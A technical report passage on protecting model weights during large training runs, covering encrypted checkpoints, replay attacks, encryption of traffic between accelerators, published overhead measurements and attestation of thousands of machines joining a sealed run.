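*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) presents a more elaborate design for an accelerator from the British chip company Graphcore. It uses a separate key for each session, meaning the stretch of training from one restart to the next:

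1. The chip's control unit clears the memory and signs an attestation. This covers the program, the parties to the job and, if the job is resuming, the number of the checkpoint it will load.
2. Each party checks the attestation and sends the control unit a fresh random secret in encrypted form.
3. The control unit combines these secrets into the key for the session's checkpoints.
4. At each save, circuits on the chip encrypt the data in blocks of up to a kilobyte before they reach the host's memory. Each block carries a tag that reveals tampering and a label that gives its session, checkpoint, chip and position.
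5. To resume, each party sends its secret from the old session and a new one. The control unit recreates the old key to read the checkpoint and makes a new key for later saves.

The new key matters when a run resumes from an older checkpoint. Suppose a run saves checkpoints 50 and 51, then fails and resumes from 50. It will soon save another checkpoint 51 with different contents. Using the same key and label for both would break the encryption, which is safe only if each combination is used once. A new key and session number ensure that the combination never repeats.

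This design protects the model from the company that runs the computers, but not from the model's developer. The control unit derives the checkpoint key from the parties' secrets, so if the developer is the only party and its staff keep a copy of the secret, they can derive the key and decrypt the files on any computer. To make the weights non-exportable, the secrets would have to come from other enclaves or HSMs that never reveal them.

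The researchers built the encryption circuits into a real chip, where the security features took up less than 1 percent of the area. They trained small image-recognition models on a single chip, and sealing lengthened training by anywhere from 3 percent for the largest model to 58 percent for the smallest. Nearly all the extra time went on setting up the encryption circuits, so it would matter much less in a run that lasts weeks. But the prototype could not yet resume from a sealed checkpoint, the most important step after a failure.

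Encrypting a large model's checkpoint should still add little time or storage. Suppose 5,000 accelerators split a 14-terabyte checkpoint, so each saves 2.8 gigabytes. One of Graphcore's encryption circuits processes 16 gigabytes a second and would encrypt that share in under 0.2 seconds. The labels and tags would add about 3 percent to the file size.

Encryption also makes old copies easier to get rid of. If the hardware destroys the only key to a session, every checkpoint from that session becomes unreadable, including backups that someone forgot to delete. The developer would first have to be certain that it no longer needed them.

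### Replay of old checkpoints

An enclave cannot determine from encryption alone whether a checkpoint is the latest one. An attacker who controls the storage can keep an old encrypted file and supply it at the next restart. The file is genuine and its tags are correct, so the enclave will accept it unless it has another record to check the file against. Security researchers call this a rollback or replay attack, and *Rollbaccine* (2025) cites enclave defences dating back to at least 2017.

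Replaying an old checkpoint can waste computing time or undo a correction the developer made to the model, though it does not directly reveal weights. If a training program may report only a certain amount of information to staff and keeps the running total in its checkpoint, an attacker could also reset that total by restoring an old checkpoint after each report, and so collect far more than the limit allows.

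*MammothDP* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a system that trains decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, on several owners' private data. Its saved state includes a privacy budget, which limits how much the results may reveal about that data. The enclave also keeps a chain of fingerprints:

*history*(new) = hash(*history*(old) followed by the new data)

Each fingerprint depends on everything that came before it. The enclave stores the latest fingerprint in its saved state, and a separate protected record holds the same value. When the enclave restarts, it continues only if the two match, so an old file with an old fingerprint fails the check.

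Graphcore's design does not guarantee that a checkpoint is the latest, because that would need trusted permanent storage. A chip does reject blocks that someone has altered, moved or mixed in from another checkpoint. The parties see the checkpoint's number in the attestation before they send their secrets, so a party that keeps its own record could refuse an old checkpoint. With a failure every few hours, the party would need software to make that decision.

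The protected record can be tiny, since it only has to hold a fingerprint and perhaps a number. Keeping it correct during a failure is harder. If the system updates the record before a new checkpoint is complete and then crashes, the enclave will reject the only usable file. Updating the record afterwards is safer, though the system will sometimes have to repeat one interval of training.

Engineers also have legitimate reasons to return to an earlier checkpoint, such as faulty new code or a sudden jump in the loss. A rule that allows only the latest checkpoint would prevent this, so a sealed run would need a way to approve a specific earlier checkpoint and keep a permanent log of the decision.

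### Restarting on a different number of machines

A training run often resumes on different hardware than it was using when it saved the checkpoint. It may continue with one machine fewer after a failure, and ByteDance adds machines to its runs when training on longer inputs. The software then has to divide the weights and running averages into new slices.

Graphcore's labels tie each block to a particular chip and a particular part of that chip. Each part reads only its own blocks, so a checkpoint from 1,000 chips would not load directly onto 999. A more flexible design could label each block by its place in the model, such as a table and a range of rows. Any approved enclave could then fetch the blocks it needs, and the session and checkpoint numbers would still prevent an attacker from mixing old and new blocks.

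If any machine may need any block of the checkpoint, the simplest arrangement is to give every machine the same key. A thief who breaks into one enclave can then decrypt the whole checkpoint. Separate keys for separate slices would limit how much the thief could decrypt, but the key service would have to hand out new combinations of keys each time the layout changed.

### Who needs the key

Encryption protects a checkpoint in storage and in transit with little overhead. The people who run the disks, backups and archives never need to read the checkpoint, so a sealed training run can be designed without trusting them. Any program that uses the checkpoint does have to be trusted, because it needs the key.

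Restarts are the most frequent case. ByteDance's three-month run had 175 incidents on about 1,200 machines. If every machine had needed to fetch the key again after each incident, the key service would have released it about 210,000 times. Starting spare machines in advance and leaving most machines in place during updates could reduce this number, but each replacement would still have to pass its checks before receiving the key. The developer also cannot disconnect the key service between loads, as it can for serving, because failures are unpredictable.

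Conversion is less frequent but needs a more powerful program. Before the model can go into service, software has to gather the slices, discard the running averages and write the weights in the format that servers use. An auditor would reject a serving program that wrote out the weights, but the converter exists to do so. It can still keep them sealed if it runs in an enclave and encrypts its output for another enclave. Graphcore's design allows for this by having the chip encrypt the final model at the end of training for receivers that the parties have named in advance.

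Evaluation jobs may be the hardest to control. Developers test the model throughout a run to see whether it is improving and to catch errors. At Meta, for instance, evaluations have exposed silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without warning. Researchers write new tests as they go, and each test that loads a checkpoint itself is another program that could leak the weights. Alternatively, a fixed, audited program could load the checkpoint and run the tests' prompts through the model, much as a serving enclave does with users' prompts. Researchers could then change the tests freely outside the enclave, but they would see only the model's answers, and any test that examines the weights directly would still need the key.

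## Encrypting the traffic between accelerators

A training run saves a checkpoint every few minutes or hours, but its accelerators exchange gradients at every step, and in many runs they also exchange the weights. A trillion-weight model has about 2 terabytes of gradients to add up at each step. This data travels over cables and circuit boards outside the chips, so a sealed run has to encrypt it too.

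### How accelerators add up their gradients

In the simplest form of parallel training, called data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model. NVIDIA's communication software normally adds up the accelerators' gradients by passing data around a ring, an operation called an all-reduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, explain this all-reduce using three GPUs, here called A, B and C. Each GPU cuts its gradient into pieces 1, 2 and 3, so "A1" is A's version of piece 1.

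| Step | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 |
| 2 | A3 + C3 | A1 + B1 | B2 + C2 |
| 3 | Total of piece 2 | Total of piece 3 | Total of piece 1 |
| 4 | Total of piece 1 | Total of piece 2 | Total of piece 3 |

During the first two steps, each GPU adds what it receives to its own version of that piece. Each GPU then holds the finished total for one piece, and the GPUs pass these totals around in the last two steps. With *n* GPUs, the operation takes 2 × (*n* − 1) steps.

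Someone tapping only the cable from A to B would record the totals of pieces 1 and 2, but not piece 3, because B computes that total itself. In general, one cable carries all but 1/*n* of the finished sum, so a single tap captures a larger share of it in a longer ring.

Sharded training sends the weights over the cables between accelerators. Each accelerator stores only a slice of each layer, so it fetches the other slices before computing with that layer and discards them afterwards. It does this in the forward pass and usually again in the backward pass. The accelerators then sum their gradients, and each receives only the total for its own slice. If *n* accelerators send the slices around a ring, a single cable carries all but 1/*n* of the weights in each pass.

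In a common halfway arrangement, each accelerator keeps all the working weights but only a slice of the optimizer state. It updates the matching slice of the weights and sends the new values to the others, so here too nearly all the weights cross every cable once per step.

The largest runs combine these methods with others that divide the model's calculations among accelerators. Each ring then handles only one part of the model, so a thief would need to tap several places to collect the whole model.

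### What a wiretapper would learn

When a model's weights are sharded across accelerators, a wiretapper can capture them directly from the traffic. At Meta's pace of about 20 seconds per training step, someone with enough taps could record all the model's current weights in less than half a minute.

Gradients are less useful, because they describe changes to the weights. A thief who already has an earlier copy can apply those changes to it. In the simplest training method, the weights after *T* more steps are

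*w*(later) = *w*(earlier) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ)

With Adam, the thief would also have to recompute the two running averages, which requires the run's settings and preferably the optimizer state from the same checkpoint. The earlier copy could even be the random initial weights. Anyone who knew those and recorded every gradient since the first step could rebuild the entire model.

Recording every gradient from a 90-day run with 20-second steps and 2 terabytes of gradients per step would take about 780,000 terabytes of storage. The thief could instead apply each gradient to a stolen copy of the weights and then discard it, but the equipment would have to process about 100 gigabytes a second without anyone noticing it. The gradients may also add little to a late checkpoint, which already contains most of the training, so they would be useful mainly to someone with a much earlier copy.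 Working out the weights from gradients alone would be far harder.

An attacker with access to the cable might also alter gradients to change what the model learns. Encryption alone doesn't reliably prevent this, so each message needs an authentication tag, like those on the blocks of Graphcore's sealed checkpoints.

### Why serving exposes less

A serving machine loads the weights once and keeps them in the accelerators' memory. According to NVIDIA, each GPU in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so the 72 GPUs have up to about 20.7 terabytes in total, enough for ten copies of a two-terabyte model. While the machine answers requests, the links between GPUs carry mainly intermediate results, which depend on the weights and may reveal a user's data but do not contain the weights.

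The 16 terabytes of data needed to train a trillion-weight model would also fit in that rack, with a little room for temporary values. But one rack would take far too long to train the model, so developers spread training over many racks, and the weights and gradients have to travel between them.

### The University of Southern California measurements

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, tried to measure the overhead of encrypting this traffic. They assumed that an attacker could read or alter anything outside the packages that hold the main processor and the GPUs. Each GPU therefore has to encrypt and tag every piece of data it sends, and check and decrypt every piece it receives. It must do this even when it only forwards a finished total, because each pair of neighbours uses a different key.

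In one all-reduce, each GPU goes through 2 × (*n* − 1) steps and performs two cryptographic operations in each, making 4 × (*n* − 1) in total. One training step usually involves several all-reduces. The software starts sending each part of the gradient as soon as it is ready, so that data can travel while the GPU computes the rest. With *k* all-reduces, the count becomes

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

On four GPUs, each all-reduce takes 12 operations. The image-recognition model ResNet-50 needs 5 all-reduces per step, or 60 operations, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, needs 142, or 1,704 operations.

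The researchers tested six models. With two GPUs, encryption made a step about 2 to 17 times as long. With four GPUs, steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and GPT-2 XL's took 41.6 times as long. The average must be a geometric mean or something similar, because the smaller GPT-2 model slowed about as much as GPT-2 XL, and the arithmetic mean of the six would be above 16. With eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL's steps took about 82 times as long, and encryption and tagging accounted for nearly 99 percent of each step.

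Most of this overhead came from the many separate transfers. Letting gradients accumulate into batches of about 430 megabytes instead of 44 cut the number of transfers per step for GPT-2 XL from 145 to 9 and reduced the encryption overhead by 90 percent. Steps then took 1.62 times as long as unprotected ones on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. Doubling these larger batches removed only one more transfer and made each transfer much slower.

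Sharded training of GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took only 21 percent longer with encryption. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the GPUs exchanging less data than in ordinary data parallelism. That explanation is doubtful, since sharded training normally moves about one and a half times as much. A more likely reason is that the GPUs exchanged data only five times per step, which fits the result with larger batches.

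### Problems with the test

The slowdowns of 40 and 80 times are a poor guide to how much encryption would slow a modern run. At the time, NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption routines. These ran on the same GPU circuits that train the model, and computing the authentication tags was especially slow because each stage of a tag depends on the one before. Dedicated encryption circuits would not take computing time away from training.

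The team compared its routines with a real H100 in confidential mode, and the training times agreed to within 16 percent. But that test used a single GPU, so it checked only transfers between the main processor and the GPU, not the transfers between GPUs that caused nearly all the slowdown in the main experiments.

The workload also made the slowdown from encryption look large. GPT-2 XL filled so much of each GPU's memory that the researchers trained it on one example per GPU at a time. The size of a gradient depends on the number of weights, not the number of examples, so each GPU did very little computing for each 6-gigabyte exchange. If encryption adds 40 times the computing time for one example, it would add only 40 percent to the computing time for a batch of 100, assuming that computing time grows in proportion to batch size.

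The models were also small. Six gigabytes of 32-bit gradients correspond to about 1.5 billion weights, several hundred times fewer than the largest current models have. The finding most likely to hold at larger scale is that each encrypted exchange has a fixed overhead, so sending data in a few large transfers adds less overhead than sending it in many small ones.

### Encrypted links in NVIDIA's hardware

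NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100, do not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA left this encryption out of Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode to improve performance. The mode is safe only if nobody can tap the links or the switches that join them. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study, also described this traffic as unprotected. No cloud company then offered Blackwell, the next generation, in confidential form, so outsiders could hardly measure how much encrypting the links would reduce performance.

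Blackwell's encrypted links rely on dedicated circuits that encrypt nearly as fast as the link can carry data, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the protection is meant to stop basic physical attacks, such as a probe inserted into a connection, but not sophisticated ones.

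In the Vera Rubin NVL72, link encryption covers the whole 72-GPU rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* dates the first production shipments to autumn 2026. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for the protected rack but has not backed this up with training measurements. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports only inference measurements, made on Blackwell, in which throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent.

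### Training speed on real encrypted links

Two companies other than NVIDIA have measured training on Blackwell, both in June 2026. Both sell confidential AI services and so have a commercial interest, but their results are less favorable than NVIDIA's inference figures.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai trained two in-house models on eight B200 GPUs, changing only the confidential-computing settings between runs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The table converts Tinfoil's throughput losses into increases in step time so that the two sets of results can be compared.

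| Source | Training job | Hardware | Links encrypted | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Sharded training, GPT-2 XL | 2 GPUs | Emulated in software | 21% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 8 B200s | Yes | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 8 B200s | Yes | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 8 B200s | Yes | 11% |
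| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | Yes | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | Yes | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | No | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | No | 48% |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, and accelerators constantly send tokens to one another. Encryption slows LoRA proportionally more than full fine-tuning because LoRA does less computing in each step but has much of the same fixed overhead.

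Excluding LoRA, confidential training on eight Blackwell GPUs took 11 to 27 percent longer. If the same held for a large run, 90 days of training would become 100 to 114. A developer could avoid the delay by buying more accelerators. Either the delay or the extra hardware would be expensive, but the overhead is far smaller than in the Southern California results. Graphcore's sealed prototype had low overhead, but that test used a single chip, so it isn't a fair comparison.

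The companies disagree about what causes the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. In their tests, encryption slowed an all-reduce on four GPUs from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. The paper gives the loss as 10 percent, but these figures amount to 16 percent. Encryption also made a short message between two GPUs take about four times as long.

Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and an extra 9 to 13 on Hopper, whose links carry unencrypted data. They conclude that most of this delay is fixed setup time that confidential mode adds inside NVIDIA's closed firmware. Training on the H200 slowed by 22 percent even though its links were unencrypted, which supports their conclusion. But the H200 and B300 tests used different models, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how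 much encryption slows training.

The 8-bit result is also hard to explain. Asad and Grunseid suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the computing part of a step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But without protection, their 8-bit steps took longer than their 16-bit steps, at 14.5 seconds compared with just under 14. Developers who want to train in 8-bit formats would need to find out what caused the extra delay before relying on either figure.

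All these tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine. Neither company measured confidential training across many machines, which a frontier developer would need.

### Traffic beyond the rack

A run with 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 Vera Rubin racks. Blackwell's encrypted links join only eight GPUs, so the same run would need 12,500 groups. The groups exchange data over an ordinary data-centre network, which is easier to tap than the short connections inside a server. An administrator can often set a network switch to copy its traffic to another port without touching a cable.

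Training normally sends data across this network by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which avoids copying everything through the main processors. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes how a network card can read data straight from one GPU's memory and send it to a card on another machine, which writes it into the memory of a GPU there. RDMA can run over InfiniBand, a type of network built for large computing clusters, or over Ethernet.

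On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode prevented the network card from reading the GPU's memory directly because the card was outside the enclave. Data had to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the receiving GPU. Each transfer between a GPU and its CPU also passed through a staging area that held only encrypted data.

The detour through the processor is slow. In tests, the path between a GPU and the processor carried about 10 gigabytes a second, because about one processor core at a time encrypted each GPU's traffic. By comparison, NVIDIA's network cards for the Blackwell generation carry up to 100 gigabytes a second per GPU.

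The 41-billion-weight model has 82 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, split among eight GPUs. If many such groups trained together, each GPU would have to send about 20 gigabytes over the network in every step. That would take 0.2 seconds at the cards' full speed and at least 2 seconds by the detour, compared with a step of about 16 seconds. The software could hide some of the delay by computing while the data is sent. Still, this rough estimate suggests that crossing the network could slow training as much as all the other protections combined. Lee and colleagues also expected encryption on the main processors to become the biggest bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

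A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), should remove the detour. It lets a GPU or network card join the enclave and encrypts data in hardware as it travels between these devices and the processor. The network card could then read GPU memory directly again. The processor and the devices must all support TDISP, and in mid-2026 the hardware and drivers were not yet available for the system that Asad and Grunseid used. NVIDIA lists TDISP among the features of Vera Rubin.

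The data also needs encryption on the network. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 cards, which connect Vera Rubin racks, have circuits for this, and Tech Edition reports encryption at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second for the platform. If the card does the encrypting, it receives the data unencrypted, so a sealed run would have to treat the card as trusted and check its firmware by attestation. The cables and switches beyond the card would carry only encrypted data.

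An observer of encrypted traffic could still see how much data passes and when, and might use this to estimate the model's size and the length of each step. Every pair of machines that communicates also needs a shared key, and managing these keys becomes a large task in a run with thousands of machines. Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, listed secure links and key management among the problems in accelerator clusters that still needed help from security experts. Runs that span several data centres add longer links outside the developer's buildings.

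### Switches that add up gradients

Some switches can do arithmetic on the data they forward. In a ring, each accelerator sends data nearly twice the size of its gradient, because it first helps to compute the totals and then passes them on. With a switch that does the addition, each accelerator sends its gradient once and gets the total back, which cuts the data it sends by about half. NVIDIA calls its version SHARP and builds it into the NVLink switches of the Vera Rubin rack. According to NVIDIA, SHARP cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50 percent and can shorten some multi-GPU calculations by up to 20 percent.

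The switch has to read gradients to add them, because the sum of two values under ordinary encryption is meaningless. NVIDIA places Blackwell's NVLink switch outside the trusted area, so confidential mode turns off addition in the switch, and the GPUs go back to adding gradients themselves. Hopper's switches are inside the trusted area and can read the unencrypted traffic. Verma and Drean think the change is good for security but accounts for part of Blackwell's extra slowdown in confidential mode.

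Vera Rubin has encrypted links and switches that can add gradients, but using the two together would require the switches to decrypt each gradient, add it and encrypt the result. The switches would therefore need keys and attestation, like any other part of the enclave. Putting a few switches per rack inside the trusted area seems manageable, since they sit beside the GPUs they serve. Doing the same in the wider network would be riskier, because one switch near the top could handle gradients from thousands of machines, and anyone who broke into it would see all those gradients.

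The accelerators could in principle hide their gradients from the switch and still let it add them. Each would add secret random numbers to its gradient, chosen so that they cancel out across all the accelerators. The switch would receive only random-looking values, but their total would be correct. This works for whole numbers, but gradients are usually in formats that round after every addition, so large random numbers would wipe out the small gradient values. The accelerators would first have to convert their gradients to whole numbers. Every accelerator would also have to take part, because the random numbers cancel only if none is missing. Hardware fails often in large clusters, so the run would need a way to repeat the exchange whenever a machine dropped out.

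## Admitting thousands of machines to one sealed run

Encrypted links keep out wiretappers, but every machine in the run holds the keys to its own links and computes with readable weights. A sealed run therefore needs a way to decide which machines may join, including those that replace failed machines during the run.

### Why one bad machine is enough

In sharded training, an attacker who controls one machine can collect the weight slices its group sends it, without tapping any cables. The attacker can also use that machine to send false gradients, which its neighbours will accept because the gradients carry valid authentication tags.

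The risk grows with the number of machines. If each of *N* machines has an independent chance *p* of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the chance *p* that a machine is compromised is 1 in 10,000, and machines are independent, a run with 10,000 machines has a 63 percent chance of including at least one compromised machine. Real machines share firmware and suppliers, so one flaw may expose all of them at once. Serving has the same weakness, because every server or rack holds the weights. But an owner can restrict a dangerous finished model to a few servers, while training a large model requires many machines.

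Keeping the model on a small trusted core does not solve this. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which an enclave on an ordinary processor holds the model and optimizer state, while GPUs outside it calculate the gradients. The enclave recomputes random samples of the GPUs' work to catch errors. These checks can show that the training was done correctly, but a GPU needs readable weights to calculate a gradient, so the weights still leave the enclave.

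### How a machine joins

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, require accelerators to authenticate each other before they exchange data. Each accelerator must also be able to prove its identity and configuration without relying on the host computer. Combining these requirements with the attestation and key release used in serving gives the following procedure:

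1. The machine answers a coordinator's challenge with attestations of its training program and of the firmware in its processor, accelerators and other main parts. Each part has its own root of trust, a protected circuit that signs its measurements.
2. The coordinator checks the attestations against its approved list, as a key service does in serving.
3. The coordinator checks that all the parts belong to the same machine.
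4. The coordinator sends the machine the run's keys in encrypted form.
5. The new machine and its neighbours authenticate each other and open encrypted links. The machine loads its slice of the latest checkpoint, and the communication software rebuilds the ring.

The coordinator should itself run in an enclave, because otherwise its administrator could admit any machine. NVIDIA offers services for much of step 2. One verifies attestations, another supplies the approved measurements for NVIDIA products, and a third reports whether certificates are still valid.

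Two attacks make step 3 harder than it looks. In a relay attack, an attacker's server that has no genuine protected GPU forwards the coordinator's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's valid answer as its own. In a substitution attack, the attacker swaps one part of an approved machine for another. Binding the separate components into one trusted system would prevent both attacks, but Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list this among the problems that the industry still has to solve.

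NVIDIA leaves serial numbers out of the reference lists for its switch equipment and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. A match with the approved values therefore shows that a part is a genuine product with approved firmware, but not that it is the particular part the developer bought and inspected, so the coordinator also needs an inventory. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes one for inference, a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in Apple's fleet. Apple can add entries to the ledger but cannot delete them. For parts that could leak user data, Apple also requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so that a flaw in one vendor's chip is not enough to defeat the check.

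### Pairwise keys and group keys

The coordinator could give every pair of machines a separate key. A run with 10,000 machines has almost 50 million pairs, although in practice most machines exchange data with only a few neighbours. A single group key is simpler to manage, but it lets any member decrypt all the traffic, and a valid authentication tag no longer identifies which member sent a message.

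Network engineers already use group keys on Ethernet links encrypted with the MACsec standard. The members of a group elect one of themselves as key server, and it distributes keys to the rest. Members send their messages to a shared group address, which reduces the number of messages needed to add a participant (Seaman, 2025, *MKA optimization for group CAs*). A sealed run should not elect its key server, however, because a corrupted member could win the election and keep sending keys to a machine that the coordinator had expelled.

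Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI and supercomputer networks, comes closer to what a training run needs. Its consortium, which includes AMD, Broadcom and Intel, launched publicly in July 2023 (*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, 2025). According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the standard groups cooperating processes into a "job". Each network endpoint belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints in the same job, and a trusted service creates and ends the jobs. A job can also encrypt its traffic, and Broadcom (2026) lists Ultra Ethernet's group keys among the security options for AI clusters. Belonging to a job does not show what software a machine is running, so the trusted service would have to admit only machines that had passed attestation.

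### Serving one machine at a time

Admitting a machine to a serving fleet is much simpler. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes the steps for one virtual machine that runs an encrypted model, and none of those steps involves another inference server.

If a server fails, the others can take over its requests while a replacement goes through the same procedure. A slow check temporarily reduces the fleet's capacity but doesn't interrupt the other servers.

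Unlike inference, a training run has to stop or change its layout when it loses a machine, and thousands of accelerators may be idle until a spare passes its checks and receives its keys.

### Admissions per day in a run of 10,000 machines

With eight GPUs per server, Meta's interruption rates imply roughly one failure per server every 433 days for its 32,000-GPU job and every 156 days for its 100,000-GPU cluster. The table applies both rates to 10,000 servers, assuming that every failure takes out one server.

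| | One failure per server every 433 days | One failure per server every 156 days |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements admitted per day | 23 | 64 |
| Average time between failures | 62 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Replacements over 90 days | About 2,100 | About 5,800 |
| Time lost if each admission holds up the run for 5 minutes | 8% | 22% |

If the failed servers return from repair, each needs another check, which doubles the total to between 46 and 128 a day, still a light load for the coordinator. But if every failure restarts all 10,000 machines and each must be checked again, the coordinator would handle 230,000 to 640,000 checks a day. At one second per check, checking the machines one at a time would make a single restart last nearly three hours. To avoid that delay, the coordinator would have to check hundreds of machines at once or let healthy machines keep their keys while the run recovers.

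The stall matters more than the number of checks. A developer can shorten it by attesting spare machines in advance and withholding the keys until a failure occurs. A spare that already held current weights could join faster, but it would be one more machine to protect. The run can also continue for a while without the missing machine. In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a step instead of going back to a checkpoint. Meta's separate replicas also keep most of the run going, which leaves a few minutes for a careful check.

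If a check is so strict that it wrongly refuses 1 percent of sound machines, it will refuse 100 of the first 10,000. Staff with an expensive cluster standing idle will then want a way to override it, which an attacker could also use. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise operations on protected models and their keys, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Applying that rule to overrides would be safer than trusting one engineer, but it would be slow for a run that loses a machine every half hour.

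### Firmware versions, repairs and patches

A training cluster rarely has identical firmware everywhere. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) required different minimum firmware versions for different models of Hopper GPU in its single-GPU confidential mode. NVIDIA distributes firmware for one type of switch equipment in three packages, so if the developer accepts two versions of each package, that equipment alone has eight valid combinations.

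Some firmware combinations are valid only briefly. NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for the two switch chips in that equipment because it expects them to run the same firmware, except for short periods when only one has been updated. Its management controller package also always includes firmware for a second chip, and both chips' firmware must match the same reference list. A machine that stops halfway through an update can therefore fail attestation even if no one has attacked it.

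Updates can't always wait until the run ends. One release of NVIDIA's Hopper firmware made a GPU or switch more likely to disappear from its server's internal connection after a power cycle, and the next release fixed this. A security flaw is more urgent, because an attacker can exploit the old firmware for as long as it stays on the approved list. Removing the old version from the list at once would shut out every machine that had not yet been updated. If the developer updates 100 machines at a time and each group takes half an hour, updating all 10,000 would take 50 hours, and the coordinator would have to accept the flawed version throughout. Stopping the whole run to update every machine together would eliminate the flaw sooner but waste computing time.

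When a GPU is replaced, someone must add the new one's identity to the inventory, and the technician who installs it has a chance to tamper with the server. Thiergart and colleagues would have developers inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They would also require two fully vetted people to be present in the protected area and to escort any outside technician. With dozens of failures a day, the developer would need either a substantial repair staff with that level of vetting or enough spares that broken machines could wait for repair.

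### Controllers below the operating system

A server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely switch the machine on and off, monitor it and install firmware. It has its own network connection and works even when the main operating system is not running. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Such an attack can persist after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced, and many security tools cannot detect it.

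The controller is hard to leave out of the trusted group because it can change startup settings and install firmware on other parts. In the switch equipment described above, it also requests the signed measurements from each root of trust. A corrupted controller could not forge the signatures, but it could withhold measurements or try to pass on those from another machine.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own attack team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Because one management network reaches many servers, a single compromised controller can give an attacker lasting access to a whole fleet. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the firmware security company Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, describes a demonstration with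 NVIDIA in which compromised infrastructure affected a model's reasoning in a way not visible to conventional security tools.

An enclave should prevent the controller from reading the weights, but an attacker could still use the controller to install older firmware with a known flaw and attack the enclave through it. Attestation catches this only if the coordinator checks the firmware of every part that matters and has removed the flawed version from its list of accepted versions. The coordinator also has to repeat the check, and Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation and a log that reveals tampering. Rechecking 10,000 machines every hour would take about three checks a second, which is easier than deciding what to do when a machine fails a check in the middle of a training step.

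### Network cards and switches

Only some network equipment can prove what firmware it is running. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the company's ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards, its BlueField-3 card and the NVLink switch chip in its newest racks. A cluster with other equipment may contain parts that the coordinator cannot check.

Only parts that handle readable values, such as network cards that encrypt data and switches that add up gradients, need to be in the trusted group. A switch that only forwards encrypted data can stay outside it. Nertney and Gilson report that manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently and that standards for attestation policies have gaps, so a coordinator for a mixed cluster would need separate rules for each type of device.

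### Changing keys after a machine leaves

A failed machine may still hold the group key when it leaves, and it may go to a workshop with weaker security than the data centre. An attacker who had recorded encrypted traffic could extract the key there and decrypt the recording. The machine should therefore erase its memory, and the coordinator should give the remaining members a new key so that the old one cannot decrypt later traffic. The coordinator should also remove the machine from its inventory until it is repaired, because the signing key built into each chip remains valid. Guo and Tomlinson note that accelerators sometimes fail to clear their memory properly between jobs, which could leave weights behind as well as keys.

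Renewing keys protects only the training that follows, because a bad machine keeps any weights it has already copied. Late in a run, the remaining training may add only a small part of the model's value.

Researchers have tested related methods in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In *DIST-FL* (2026), server enclaves attest one another before training, and one of them derives a fresh key for every round from the round number and a random seed, so a stolen key exposes only one round. A large run with 20-second steps would need 4,320 keys a day if it changed keys at every step. Sending one key to 10,000 machines takes less than a megabyte of data. Timing is harder, because a machine that changes keys late cannot read its neighbours' messages and holds up the ring.

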